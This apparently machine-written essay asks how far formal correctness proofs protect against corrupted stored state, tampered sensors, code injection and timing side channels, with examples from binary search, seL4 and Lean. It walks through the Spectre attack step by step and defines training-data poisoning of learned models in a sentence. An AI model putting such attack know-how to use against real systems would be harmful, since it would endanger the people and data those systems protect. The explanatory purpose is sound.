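# When attacks on stored state, sensors and training data violate a formal specification

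## What a formal specification and its proof say about an attack

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove that a computer system behaves as its designers require. An engineer builds a mathematical model of the system, writes the requirement as a formula, and constructs a proof that a computer program checks step by step. Engineers have done this for operating-system kernels, cryptographic libraries and models of braking cars. Unlike a test, which checks a single run, a proof covers every run in the model, usually infinitely many.

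In *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, Chlipala (2018) contrasts that reach with the usual security arms race, in which defenders devise a remedy for each attack only after experiencing similar ones. A later essay, *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, makes the bolder claim that a correctness proof blocks attacks nobody has listed. Its examples include three attacks on the data a system relies on.

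An attacker overwrites stored state by changing a value that the system has saved and will read again, such as a list entry, a return address or a configuration flag. The attacker can do this through a flaw in the program or through the hardware it runs on.

An attacker distorts sensing by making the reading a controller receives differ from the physical quantity it should measure, so the controller computes correctly from a wrong input. For instance, the attacker might aim a laser at a car's distance sensor.

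An attacker poisons training data by adding, removing or altering the examples a model learns from. The trained model later runs exactly as coded and gives answers that the attacker has shaped.

### States, runs and the formula A → [P]G

A state is the value of everything the model tracks at one moment. A program's state is the contents of its variables, and a car's might be its speed, its acceleration and its distance to the next obstacle. A behaviour is one possible run of the system, a sequence of states together with the inputs and outputs. Basin (2021), in *Formal Methods for Security*, uses "trace" for much the same thing.

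A specification defines in logic which behaviours a system may show, and the system is correct if it shows only those. One of Basin's examples is the rule that only the owner of a file may view its content. A single state in which somebody else is viewing the file violates the rule, and nothing the system does afterwards can undo the violation. Rules that something bad must never happen are called safety properties, and many security requirements take this form.

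Proofs about real systems also need assumptions: conditions on the hardware, the inputs or the surroundings that the proof takes for granted. The guarantee is what the proof shows to hold in every behaviour that meets those assumptions. One formula ties the pieces together:

A → [P]G

A stands for the assumptions, P for the model of the system and G for the guarantee. The arrow means "if … then", and the square brackets mean "after every run of". The whole formula means that if A holds at the start, then G holds after every run of P.

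*Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Xiang, Fulton and Chong, 2021) uses this form for a car that has to stop before it hits an obstacle. G is d > 0, where d is the distance to the obstacle. A includes the condition 2Bd > v², where v is the car's speed and B is the rate at which the brakes slow it. This condition means that the stopping distance, v²/(2B), is shorter than the distance to the obstacle. P repeats two steps any number of times. First, the controller chooses to brake, or to accelerate if a calculation shows that the car can still stop in time afterwards. Then the car moves according to the laws of motion for any length of time up to a fixed limit. Because P may stop after any number of repetitions, and the last period of motion can have any length up to the limit, requiring G to hold after every run means requiring it to hold at every moment of the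 drive.

### What the proof closes and what it leaves open

A proof of A → [P]G shows that the code meets its specification, provided that P describes the code faithfully. It does not show that G captures what people wanted, that the machine and its surroundings satisfy A, or that the real attacker has only the powers the model allows.

"Correct" can mean that code meets its specification or that it does what was intended. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) describes a function that should add one to a whole number but subtracts one. Its only specification is its type, which requires it to take a whole number and return a whole number, so the function is formally correct but useless.

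Lean-zip, a compression library, is a more serious case. It is written in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and one of its main theorems fits the formula above: for any data smaller than one gigabyte (A), compressing and then decompressing (P) gives back the original data (G). *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an AI agent attacked the library with fuzzers, tools that feed a program masses of malformed input, after the theorems and documentation had been removed to hide that the theorems existed. Nearly 106 million runs found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found two bugs outside it. One was in the module that reads archive headers, which had no theorems at all and crashed on a 156-byte file whose header listed several exabytes of contents. The other was in Lean's runtime, a layer of C++ code that every Lean program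 runs on and every Lean proof assumes is correct. A request for almost 2⁶⁴ bytes overflowed the runtime's arithmetic, so the runtime reserved about 23 bytes and then tried to read the full amount into them.

That no bugs were found in the verified part is some evidence that the proof helped, but the proof probably deserves less credit than the story suggests, because Lean's type system already prevents whole classes of memory error even without a proof about compression.

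Basin places the remaining doubts at the two ends of the stack. The specification at the top may lack a requirement, and the hardware at the bottom may not conform to its model. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018), a paper on the fine print of formal proofs, illustrates the hardware problem with Rowhammer, an attack that changes memory cells without writing to them. Rowhammer shows that the machine does not match a model in which only a write to a cell can change that cell, but a proof about that model remains valid.

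Murray and van Oorschot also sort assumptions by who has control over them. Whoever installs a system can ensure that some of them hold, for example by switching off a feature that the proof does not cover. Others concern the domain, such as the assumption that hardware works as its makers describe. The rest concern the attacker's abilities and make up the attacker model, a precise statement of what the attacker can read, change and choose, and how often. In Basin's example, access controls may protect the files on a computer's disk against someone on the network but fail against someone who removes the disk and reads it elsewhere.

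Even the claim that a proof exists assumes that the checker accepts only valid proofs. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, reported that every version of Lean up to 4.31.0 could accept a proof of 0 = 1 if a malicious program ran inside Lean while it built a project. In July 2026, a forged disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, passed both Lean's own checker and an independently written one. Lean's developers had a fix in the nightly builds the day after the bug came to light. The forgery relied on an engineered collision, two expressions to which Lean assigned the same short fingerprint. An honest proof is unlikely to have contained such a collision by accident, so the danger lies in proofs from someone with a reason to cheat. Less than a year earlier, Computer Things had listed checker bugs only for completeness, describing them as far rarer than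 anything else that goes wrong with verified code.

### Four verdicts on an attack

Binary search is a convenient test case because its specification is short. The program looks for a number in a list by checking the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the number, and repeating on the remaining half. The proof assumes that the list is in ascending order. It guarantees that the program returns a position where the number appears, or −1 if the number is not in the list.

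Suppose the attacker chooses only the number to search for. The proof covers every number, so no number can make the program return a false answer. Getting a false answer this way would be an excluded attack. Its steps lie in the proof's model, and it would cause a violation, which is behaviour that actually occurs and that the specification forbids. The proof therefore shows that the attack cannot happen.

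If the attacker can replace the list before the search starts, but only with another list in ascending order, the guarantee stays true, because the program answers correctly about the list it reads. An attack like this, whose steps are included in the proof's model and leave the guarantee true, is a tolerated attack. The car in Xiang and colleagues also tolerates an attack once it has three speed sensors that vote, because an attacker who controls any one of them cannot change the speed the controller uses.

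An attack can leave a specification satisfied and still cause harm that the specification does not cover. If the attacker changed [1, 3, 7, 9, 12] to [1, 3, 8, 9, 12], a search for 7 returns −1, which is correct for the new list, but the person whose record was number 7 has lost it. Both verdicts can therefore apply to one attack: "tolerated" because the guarantee still holds, and "silent" because the guarantee does not cover the loss.

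Some omissions from specifications are probably accidental. OpenJML, a tool that checks Java programs, has a *binary search* example whose contract requires the program to return −1 exactly when the number is absent and a position inside the array exactly when it is present. The contract doesn't require the number to be at that position, so a program that returned 0 for every number in the array and −1 for every other number would satisfy it.

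The remaining verdict is a broken assumption, which means that the attack makes a condition of the proof false. The proof then no longer shows whether the guarantee holds. *What the Proofs Assume*, by the developers of the verified operating-system kernel seL4, states that if a cosmic ray changes memory at random, the proof's predictions "do not apply", which leaves open whether they come true.

A → [P]G remains a theorem after an attack makes A false, because an "if … then" statement with a false first half is true whatever the second half does. In that narrow sense, nothing has violated it. The violation that matters to a user is a run in which G fails, and a broken assumption may not lead to one, for two reasons. First, the proof may have assumed more than the code needs. OpenJML's contract, for instance, requires a non-empty array, yet the search procedure described above would correctly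 return −1 on an empty one. Computer Things notes that engineers sometimes add assumptions merely to make a proof easier. Second, the code may need the assumption in general, but this particular run may happen to avoid the damage.

### A sorted list after one swap

In the earlier list [1, 3, 7, 9, 12], with positions numbered from 0, a search for 7 inspects position 2 first and finds it there. The attacker swaps 1 and 7, leaving [7, 3, 1, 9, 12].

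The program is the same as before. In a search for 7 it inspects position 2, finds 1 and, since 7 is larger, discards positions 0 to 2. It then inspects position 3, finds 9 and, since 7 is smaller, discards the rest. It returns −1, although 7 stands at position 0. A search for 12 also begins with the 1 and the 9, moves right both times, and correctly returns position 4. Here are all five numbers:

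| Number sought | Entries inspected | Result | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | position 2 | holds |
| 3 | 1, 9 | −1 | fails (3 is at position 1) |
| 7 | 1, 9 | −1 | fails (7 is at position 0) |
| 9 | 1, 9 | position 3 | holds |
| 12 | 1, 9, 12 | position 4 | holds |

Part of the guarantee still holds after any corruption that ends before the search begins. The program returns a position only after checking that the entry there equals the number sought, so a user can still trust a returned position, but can no longer trust a result of −1.

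Tools can enforce the assumption on honest callers. The manual for one of them, JVerify's *Preconditions and postconditions*, uses the unsorted list 4, 1, 5 to show how the tool guards against a call that breaks the rule. But that check applies to the program's text, so it doesn't cover someone altering the list in memory while the program runs. The program could instead test the order before every search, but that would mean reading the whole list, which would remove the benefit of a fast search. The proof would also still depend on an assumption, namely that nobody changes the list between the test and the end of the search.

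The engineer can also model the attacker by adding a step to P that replaces the list with an arbitrary one. The swap then no longer breaks an assumption, because it is part of the model, but A → [P]G becomes false, and the failed search for 7 is the counterexample. Whether an attack counts as a broken assumption or as a counterexample to the specification therefore depends partly on what the engineer included in P.

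### When an attack is sufficient

Suppose that the attacker can write any values into the list, and let c stand for the values chosen and P_c for the system after that corruption. Two claims about this attack are easy to confuse:

- for some c, ⟨P_c⟩ not-G
- for every c, ⟨P_c⟩ not-G

In *Differential Dynamic Logic for Hybrid Systems*, [α]φ means that φ holds after all runs of α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ holds after at least one. The upper line therefore means that, for some choice of values, at least one run ends with the guarantee false. This is true, for example, of the list [7, 3, 1, 9, 12] with a search for 7. The lower line is false, since the attacker could also write back the original list or any other list in ascending order.

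An attack is sufficient if the attacker can cause a violation with some choice of values (the "some c" claim). Careless or random corruption might not cause one.

For binary search, the two claims are unusually close. If all the entries differ, any change that breaks the ascending order makes at least one number in the list impossible to find. At least two neighbouring entries must then be in the wrong order. The search has to pass through one of them to reach the other, and the comparison there sends it the wrong way. But a violation occurs only when someone looks up a number that the search misses. If people only ever look up 12, the swapped list never produces a wrong answer.

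In the braking car example, a speed reading that is far too low can lead the controller to accelerate when it should brake, and the car may hit the obstacle, whereas a reading that is too high only makes it brake early. Both readings break the assumption that sensed speed equals real speed, and an attacker with full control of the sensor will choose the low one. To show that such an attack is not sufficient to violate G, a defender has to prove G for every value the attacker could choose, which is the same as proving that the system tolerates the attack.

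## The argument that a correctness proof rules out subversion

Chlipala, a professor of computer science at MIT, wrote both the 2018 article and *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, a 2026 essay on his blog, Structure and Guarantees. The essay is about subversion, which means making a system serve an attacker's ends instead of its designers'. Its main case is code injection, where the attacker gets the system to run the attacker's own program.

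Code injection takes many forms. In a buffer overflow, a program sets aside memory for a user's input but fails to stop a long input from running past the end. If the next region holds machine code, the input overwrites some of it. In an SQL injection, a database runs part of the input as a command. Cross-site scripting does much the same with JavaScript in a web browser. Defences against one form tend to push attackers towards another. Once systems began to place code at unpredictable addresses, attackers developed return-oriented programming, which chains together fragments of existing code instead of adding new code.

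Chlipala argues that a specification need not mention any of these. A specification that forbade each one by name would have to include those that nobody has invented yet.

### One forbidden behaviour is enough

Suppose that engineers have proved A → [P]G for some program and suppose, in order to derive a contradiction, that the program also contains a code-injection flaw. The argument then needs three premises:

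1. The specification forbids at least one behaviour that a program in the same language could produce. The essay calls this behaviour BAD.
2. An attacker who used the flaw could make the system produce BAD.
3. The attack takes place within the runs that the proof covers. It starts from a state that satisfies A, and P allows every step of it.

By premises 2 and 3, some run of P produces BAD, and by premise 1 that run makes G false. But the proof shows that G is true after every run. In the notation used for the binary search, the flaw would imply ⟨P⟩ not-G, which contradicts the proved [P]G. So the program does not contain the flaw, and the engineers did not need to know what kind of flaw to look for. Chlipala does not number his premises, and he leaves the third one implicit.

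He likens the step to Rice's theorem, according to which no algorithm can tell for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The step is similar in that it hardly matters what a specification forbids, as long as it forbids something.

The 2018 article uses the example of Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route between two points in a network. Chlipala lists three theorems that someone might prove about a program that implements it: that it returns a shortest path, that it returns a path, or merely that it returns a list of points in the network. A program could satisfy the last theorem by always returning just its starting point. Yet an attacker who can inject code can make the program return a point outside the network, so a proof of even this weak theorem rules out the injection.

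Chlipala also gives the example of an Internet-connected lightbulb that he and his colleagues verified. Its specification describes only how the network protocol is meant to work. According to the essay, the proof still rules out a crafted packet taking over the device and adding it to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

### Why the attack has to be powerful

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which requires the attack to be sufficient, meaning that some choice of values or code leads to a violation. The proof excludes the attack because of this requirement.

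A correctness proof can rule out an attack even when the attacker doesn't want to violate the specification. Suppose somebody only wants to use the lightbulb's processor to mine cryptocurrency, and none of the runs they have in mind would break the protocol. If the attack depends on a code-injection flaw, the proof still excludes it, because the same flaw would let somebody else switch the light on against the protocol. The proof rules out any flaw that makes a violation possible, even if no attacker is interested in causing that violation.

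Conversely, if nothing an attacker can do through a flaw makes G false, the proof does not rule out the flaw, and the program may well contain it. A correctness proof therefore protects best against the flaws that give an attacker the most power, and may give no protection against flaws that give only a little.

The 2018 claim that a buffer overflow defeats "any theorem at all" about a program is close to literally true in the programming language C. As Chlipala explains in another post, *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, C treats reading the 101st element of a 100-element sequence as undefined behaviour, so the language places no limit on what the compiled program does from then on. A proof about the program's results must therefore show that the program never indexes outside the sequence, even where doing so would cause no damage on a real machine.

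Other languages are more permissive. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2025) develops its proofs for Bedrock2, a C-like language in which memory is one flat space. A write must land in memory that the program owns, but not in any particular array. An overflow from one array into spare bytes that nothing reads would therefore be an ordinary step, and a theorem about the program's output would not exclude it, though it would exclude an overflow that reached a return address. Chlipala wrote in 2018 that the claim "tends to be true", which seems right.

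### From injected code to corrupted data

Near its end, *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* extends the argument to anything that a system relies on to meet its specification but that the specification does not mention. Chlipala writes that if an attacker finds a way to overwrite stored state, presumably "either that state wasn't important, or the attacker has a simple lever" for making the system violate its specification. He reasons similarly that either the system did not need its sensor readings, or an attacker who can distort them arbitrarily can easily cause a violation. Tampering with the logic that controls the system's actions should make a violation even easier to cause, and his example is a shopping agent that keeps repeating its last order. The argument also covers poisoned training data if the learned component is an implementation detail, but he says that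 much of current deep learning does not meet this condition.

Each of these claims offers two possibilities, and whether there are only two depends on what "important" means. As before, let c be the values that the attacker chooses and P_c the system after that corruption, and assume that A holds. Then exactly one of these statements is true:

- for some c, ⟨P_c⟩ not-G
- for every c, [P_c]G

Each statement is the negation of the other. If "not important" means that no value of the state can make the guarantee false, Chlipala's two possibilities are these two statements, and his claim is true by logic alone. But if it means that nobody would mind a change in the state, the claim is about people as well as programs, and it can be false. The essay's reassurance depends on the second meaning, because few users would be reassured to learn that an attacker can change only the parts of a system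 that its specification leaves unconstrained.

### The adding service

The essay's main example shows where the two meanings differ. An Internet service receives two positive numbers, x and y, and returns a number r. One specification requires that r = x + y, and a looser one requires only that r be positive. Injected code can return zero, which violates both, so a proof that the service meets either specification rules out code injection.

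Now suppose the attacker has less power. The service stores y for a moment before adding, and a flaw lets a stranger replace the stored value. The flaw need not involve memory corruption. The service might let users correct a pending request and check that the new number is positive, but fail to check who is sending it.

Take the request 2 + 3, and add a third specification of intermediate strength, which requires r to be larger than both x and y:

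| What the attacker can do | r = x + y | r larger than x and y | r > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run injected code | fails (returns 0) | fails (returns 0) | fails (returns 0) |
| Replace the stored 3 by any whole number | fails (−2 gives 0) | fails (−2 gives 0) | fails (−2 gives 0) |
| Replace the stored 3 by any positive number | fails (1 gives 3) | fails (1 gives 3) | holds |
| Replace the stored 3 by a larger number | fails (10 gives 12) | holds | holds |

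"Fails" means that some choice by the attacker violates the specification. A proof of r = x + y rules out all four kinds of flaw, while a proof of r > 0 rules out only flaws that would let the attacker inject code or store a number of −2 or less. A program that lacks the check could pass verification against r > 0 and still return 12 to a user who asked for 2 + 3.

Chlipala's two possibilities leave out this case when "important" means important to users. The stored number matters to the person who sent it, but the specification does not constrain it, so an attacker can corrupt the number and harm that person while the program still meets its specification.

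Whether the attack violates the exact specification depends partly on what x and y refer to. If they are the numbers in memory at the moment of adding, a stored 10 makes 12 the right answer, and the specification holds. The attack violates it only if x and y are the numbers in the request as it arrived. Chlipala recommends specifications of this kind, which relate the bytes that enter a system to the bytes that leave it.

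The other is the machine's arithmetic. In the table, numbers can grow without limit. Many machines store a whole number in 32 bits, and a sum above 2,147,483,647 then typically wraps round to a negative number. On such a machine, an attacker who replaces the 3 with 2,147,483,646 makes the service return −2,147,483,648, which violates r > 0 even though the replacement was positive. Honest requests could cause the same failure, so the engineers would need to assume that x + y stays within the limit. The attack counts in Chlipala's favour, because real programs have many such edge cases and an attacker with broad control over a value will often find one.

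### What existing code can do with bad data

The table also shows why the argument is safer for code than for data. Injected code can produce any behaviour that the language can express, which by definition includes BAD, so premise 2 follows almost immediately from premise 1. Corrupted data can produce only what the existing code computes from it. If x = 2 and the attacker replaces y with a positive number, then, ignoring wrap-round, the service can return 3, 4, 5 and so on, but never 0, 1 or 2. The attack is sufficient only if the specification forbids one of the numbers that the service can still return, so premise 2 needs a separate argument for each program and specification when the attack is on data.

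The attacker's range of choice depends on what the code does with the data. A number that a program adds to another number gives an attacker little choice. Text that a program passes to a database as a command gives a great deal, as does a return address, which determines what code runs next. The text and the address are data, but the code treats them as instructions, so attacks on them usually count as code injection. Chlipala's extension is nearly as strong as his original argument when the corrupted data steers the program in this way, but much weaker when the data is only a quantity.

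Premise 1 seems the safest of the three, though a specification can rule out less than it appears to. If a program returns its result in a 64-bit register, requiring it to return a 64-bit number rules out no values, because the register cannot hold anything else. Injected code could violate that specification only by never returning, and only if the specification requires the program to return. The rule that a service outputs only positive numbers does not require any output, so a service that never outputs anything satisfies it.

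*Specifications Don't Exist*, from Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, argues that outside a few domains there is reason to believe that nobody can write a precise and coherent specification at all. This objection does little to weaken the argument about code injection, which needs only one forbidden behaviour. Galois itself gives an example of a modest specification, the one that the checker built into the programming language Rust enforces. The objection is more serious for corrupted data. Where engineers can specify only a few properties of a system, they leave more of what its users care about unconstrained, and an attacker can change it without violating the specification.

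### Spectre and Meltdown

The attacks so far change a result, but an attacker can also read a secret without changing any result. The exact specification forbids the adding service from outputting the secret, because the service may output only sums. However, Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that researchers disclosed in January 2018, leak secrets through the time that operations take, and few specifications cover timing.

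Both attacks exploit the way fast processors avoid waiting. Fetching a value from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles, so a processor keeps copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. While it waits for a value that decides what the program does next, it predicts the outcome and runs ahead, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results and restores its registers, which hold the values it is working on, but it does not restore the cache.

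Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, describe a victim program that does one small thing. It receives a number x and checks that x is a valid position in a first array. If so, it takes the byte at that position, multiplies it by 256, and reads a second array at the resulting position. The attack goes like this:

1. The attacker calls the program repeatedly with valid values of x, until the processor expects the check to succeed.
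2. The attacker makes sure that the length of the first array is not in the cache. Then the attacker sends an x far beyond the end of the array, chosen so that it points at a secret byte elsewhere in the program's memory. Say that byte is 75.
3. While the processor waits for the length, it guesses that the check will succeed, reads the 75, and fetches position 75 × 256 = 19,200 of the second array.
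4. The length arrives, the check fails, and the processor discards the work. The program carries on as if it had never read the secret.
5. The attacker times a read at each of the 256 positions in the second array that the program could have fetched. The read at 19,200 is quick, because that part of the array is in the cache, so the secret byte is 75.

The factor of 256 spaces the positions far enough apart that each falls in a separate cache block. The attacker can read the rest of the victim's memory by repeating the steps with other values of x.

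A specification of what this program returns would hold throughout, since the check rejects the bad x. Kocher and colleagues note that people had assumed a processor's wrong guesses had no consequences for security, because the processor undoes them.

Meltdown is an attack that lets a program read memory it has no permission to read, including that of the kernel, the core of the operating system. When the program tries to read a kernel address, the processor raises an exception, but on vulnerable processors later instructions may already have used the value and left a trace in the cache. In *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) read up to 503 kilobytes per second this way. They observe that the attack doesn't depend on a software flaw and that no security problem arises "on the architectural level", the abstract definition of how a processor should perform computations. Software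 can therefore leak secrets even if it has been proved correct against that definition and the proof still holds.

Premise 2 of Chlipala's argument fails for an attack that only reads data. A specification about results doesn't restrict what an attacker can read, so reading alone cannot bring about a BAD, and the attack is insufficient however much it reveals.

The attacker may use the secret later. Chlipala and his colleagues also verified the software of a garage-door opener, which should respond only to the owner because only the owner holds a certain private key. If an attacker learned that key from timing, the attacker's messages would be valid, and the opener would follow its protocol exactly when it opened the door. A leak that the protocol's specification does not cover would have broken the assumption that nobody else has the key.

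The verdict also changes if the specification mentions secrecy. Engineers might prove that nothing an attacker sees depends on a secret, but model the attacker as seeing only outputs. Carnegie Mellon's *Timing Side Channels*, a set of lecture notes, lists execution time, memory access patterns, electromagnetic radiation and power use among the things such models omit, and warns that the guarantee does not apply to an attacker who can observe them. An attacker who times a program with such a proof violates the proof's assumption about what attackers can see.

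### Adding time to the specification

Chlipala discussed Spectre and Meltdown in the 2018 article, five months after they were made public. He argues that specifications must be comprehensive and end-to-end, but still need not list attacks. To be comprehensive, the mathematical account of a program's behavior should timestamp every action an outsider can observe. An end-to-end proof should cover hardware and software together, so that neither relies on a false assumption about the other.

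*Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* explains an advantage of the end-to-end half. Engineers usually verify a system in layers, with a specification between each layer and the next, such as the definition of the programming language or of the processor's instructions. These definitions can fill whole books and can contain mistakes. Suppose an application's author thinks reading past the end of a sequence returns a safe default value, while the compiler's author treats it as undefined behaviour. Each could have a valid proof, and the combined system could still misbehave. If the engineers join the proofs into a single theorem about the whole system, any disagreement that matters to the theorem makes one of the proofs fail. Of the specifications, only the top and bottom ones then remain in the trusted base, the set of parts people assume are correct without proof.

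But proving hardware and software together removes only the mistakes that affect what the theorem covers. Chlipala acknowledges that the layers in between might still have fatal flaws "in other dimensions". A theorem that relates input bytes to output bytes could be true of a processor vulnerable to Spectre, since such a processor still returns the right bytes. The combined proof does not help against timing leaks unless the theorem also covers time.

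Timestamps alone are not enough either, because the specification must state which times are acceptable. Requiring an exact time for every operation would rule out caches, which make some operations faster than others. Allowing a range of times can leak secrets, as Lau (2026) explains in *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts*, a doctoral thesis that Chlipala supervised. Suppose a specification lets a memory access take one cycle or twenty. A processor that took one cycle when a secret bit was 0 and twenty when it was 1 would satisfy the specification on every run, but anyone who timed the access could learn the bit.

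The harm here is that the response time depends on the secret. A response after twenty cycles is harmless in itself, so finding the leak requires comparing two runs that differ only in the secret. This is awkward for Chlipala's argument, which starts from one forbidden behaviour.

Conoly and colleagues found a way to judge each run separately. They add a leakage trace to the program's state, a list of what an attacker might learn from timing: the address of every memory read and write, and the outcome of every conditional jump. For a program that reads a username u, which may leak, and a passphrase s, which may not, they require:

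∃f. p ⇓ {(t, k) | ∃u, s. t = [IN u; IN s] ∧ k = f(u)}

p ⇓ Q means that the program p finishes in a state that satisfies Q, however the details that the language leaves open are resolved. The record of inputs is t, and the leakage trace is k. The specification says that there is a function f such that every run reads a username u and a passphrase s and leaves the trace f(u). Because f is fixed before the passphrase is read, f(u) must equal the trace for every passphrase, which is possible only if the trace does not depend on the passphrase. If f could be chosen after seeing s, it could be the constant function that returns s, and a program that leaked the whole passphrase would satisfy the specification. Once f is fixed, a single run whose trace differs from f(u) violates the specification, which again provides the BAD needed for the argument.

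The full definition is more complicated because a compiler can choose, for example, where in memory to put temporary data, so two runs with identical inputs can access different addresses. Conoly and colleagues make the source of such choices an explicit part of the definition, so they can specify which choices may depend on secrets.

Their theorems extend only down to machine code. They assume that a processor leaks only what is on the list, but Spectre showed that many real processors leak more. Kocher and colleagues had called for instruction-set definitions that state what a processor may leak, and Lau's thesis proves that particular circuit designs keep to such a definition. One of her examples is a multiplier that finishes sooner when one of its inputs is zero. Its specification lets the time depend only on whether each input is zero. The processor may therefore reveal only that, and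 software has to keep secrets out of any multiplication where revealing it would matter. Lau then combines the proof about a processor with an analysis of cryptographic software to prove a single theorem about what the two together reveal, cycle by cycle.

For programs that share a machine, she instead uses a specification that requires each to behave as if it ran on its own machine, connected to the others only through a defined interface. Separate machines don't share a cache, so any design that leaks through a shared cache violates the specification. A design that leaks through any other shared component also violates it, even if no attacker has exploited that component yet. This applies Chlipala's reasoning to timing, because the specification lists the permitted flows of information and excludes all others.

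His 2018 reply was therefore realistic, although carrying it out has taken years and the results so far are for designs such as a prototype with several simple processor cores. Athalye (2024) explains in *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* that the work is hard partly because timing leaks can come from the program, the compiler or the processor, and often from how these interact, so checking each part separately may miss them.

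Even a theorem about every clock cycle leaves out other ways for information to leak. Kocher and colleagues mention that attackers have extracted cryptographic keys from power consumption, electromagnetic radiation and the sounds a device makes, none of which appear in a model that counts cycles. Under Chlipala's argument, engineers don't have to list attacks, but they still have to list what matters, including everything an attacker might observe. That list is probably much shorter, but it can still omit something well known. Lau traces the timing problem to a note that Lampson wrote in 1973, and 45 years later the standard definitions of processors still did not cover it.

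*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* describes formal verification as one layer of defence among several because of side channels (unintended routes such as timing). It criticises earlier position papers for taking the opposite view, which it says did harm. Chlipala's essay concedes the point about timing in a sentence near its end, which is in tension with the "for free" in its title.

### Where the attack enters

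Premise 3 requires the attack to occur within the runs that the proof covers. This is usually easy to grant for code injection, since the attacker sends an unusual input that exploits a mistake in the program. A proof about all inputs and all of the code covers both the input and the mistake.

It is less clear that a correctness proof rules out subversion through corrupted data. For sensors, *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* gives the example of a weakness in the software that processes the signal, and a proof that covers this software would cover the weakness. But an attacker who aims a laser at the sensor gains similar control over the reading without any mistake in the software. For stored state, the essay mentions only "a clever way" of overwriting it, which could be a bug in the program or a fault in the memory chip.

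A correctness proof rules out any of these attacks that needs a flaw in the implementation to succeed. If an attack comes from outside the proof's model, its success doesn't contradict the proof, and the attacker can cause the system to violate its specification.

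## Stored state: flaws in the program and faults beneath it

The operating-system kernel seL4 is a good test of how far a proof protects stored state, because its developers have proved an unusual amount about it and publish a list of what they have not proved. A kernel has unrestricted access to the machine, so an attacker who overwrites its data can usually take control of everything else. seL4 is a microkernel, which does only the few jobs that ordinary programs cannot, such as controlling access to memory and dividing processor time. Device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs.

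### Why a buffer overflow would break the proof

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved in *seL4* (2009) that the kernel's C code follows an abstract specification. The specification defines the effect of every request a program can make to the kernel but leaves many details open. For example, it allows the kernel to run any ready thread next (a thread is a program, or part of one, that takes its own turns on the processor), while the C code chooses a thread by searching a set of queues in order of priority.

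The theorem is that the code refines the specification, meaning that the specification allows every behaviour of the code. The proof compares the two step by step. Let s be a state of the C program and σ a state of the specification, and let R(s, σ) mean that σ correctly describes s. R might require, for example, that s and σ agree on which thread is running. For every step of the code, the developers show:

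if R(s, σ) and the code can go from s to s′, then the specification can go from σ to some σ′ with R(s′, σ′)

So if R holds once the kernel has started, it holds after every later step.

Suppose the kernel had an array of 256 queues, one for each priority, and a program asked for priority 300. If the C code didn't check the number, it would write past the end of the array, perhaps over the record of which thread is running. The specification allows the kernel either to change the thread's priority or to return an error. Neither response changes which thread is running, so no σ′ matches the new state s′, and the developers cannot complete the proof.

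They would in fact get stuck earlier. Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain in *seL4*, a shorter account of the same work, that the proof also has to show that every array access stays within bounds. This requirement catches an overflow into spare bytes that R ignores, which a theorem about results alone might miss.

This is Chlipala's argument applied to data inside a kernel, and a reply in the forum thread *Does seL4's verification story guarantee the integrity of the kernel itself* uses the same reasoning. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* accordingly lists buffer overflows first among the errors the proof excludes if its assumptions are true.

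The proof needs no list of malicious programs either. Its model allows any step by an ordinary program to change the memory open to such programs in any way. A program that corrupts its own memory is therefore a tolerated attack, while attacks that depend on an overflow in the kernel are excluded.

Binary search relied on the assumption that its list was in order. seL4 also needs its lists to be well formed. In a list with links in both directions, for instance, each backward link must point to the correct entry. But seL4's developers prove this condition instead of assuming it. They show that every step of the kernel preserves it, including steps unrelated to the list, because a stray write anywhere could damage the list. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 such conditions, which took about 80% of the effort in the first stage of the proof.

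Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the C code before the second stage, which connected a detailed design to that code. The proof exposed another 144, which were then fixed. Most were slips such as typing errors or misreadings of the design, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

The 2009 proof extended only to the C code and assumed that the compiler was correct. A compiler bug could in principle have turned a harmless assignment into a write to the wrong address. A later proof removes this assumption for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V processors by showing that the machine code behaves as the C code does. According to seL4's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the proofs for 64-bit Arm and Intel processors still extend only to the C code.

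### Protecting one program's data from another

A kernel can follow its specification and still fail to protect the programs running on it if the specification lets one program change another's data, as seL4's did. Programs on seL4 hold capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each give the right to use a particular object in a particular way. In *Provable Security*, Klein, Murray and colleagues compared the kernel's specification with the usual rules for capabilities and found two violations. A program with read-only access to a thread could gain read-write access, and another nominally read-only capability let its holder change an object's state.

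The C code was correct in both cases, since it did what the specification described. Until then, the specification did not address the harm. The developers had started building systems in ways that never produced these capabilities, so they had paid less attention to enforcing them. They changed the kernel's interface to remove both problems.

Sewell, Winwood and colleagues then proved a separate theorem in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* that limits what each program can write. A program can cause a change only if its capabilities authorise it. Because the developers already had a verified specification, they could prove this about the specification and carry the result over to the code. Klein and colleagues put the extra work at less than ten person-months, and estimate that starting from the code would have taken at least 25 person-years.

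The integrity theorem is more useful against attacks on stored state than functional correctness alone. It depends on the same assumptions about the machine, and also on how an engineer configures the system. If the engineer gives two programs write access to each other's memory, the theorem doesn't guarantee any separation between them.

### What each assumption leaves open

The seL4 developers' published list of proof assumptions includes assembly code, boot code, hardware management, hardware and direct memory access. Each leaves a different way to overwrite stored state.

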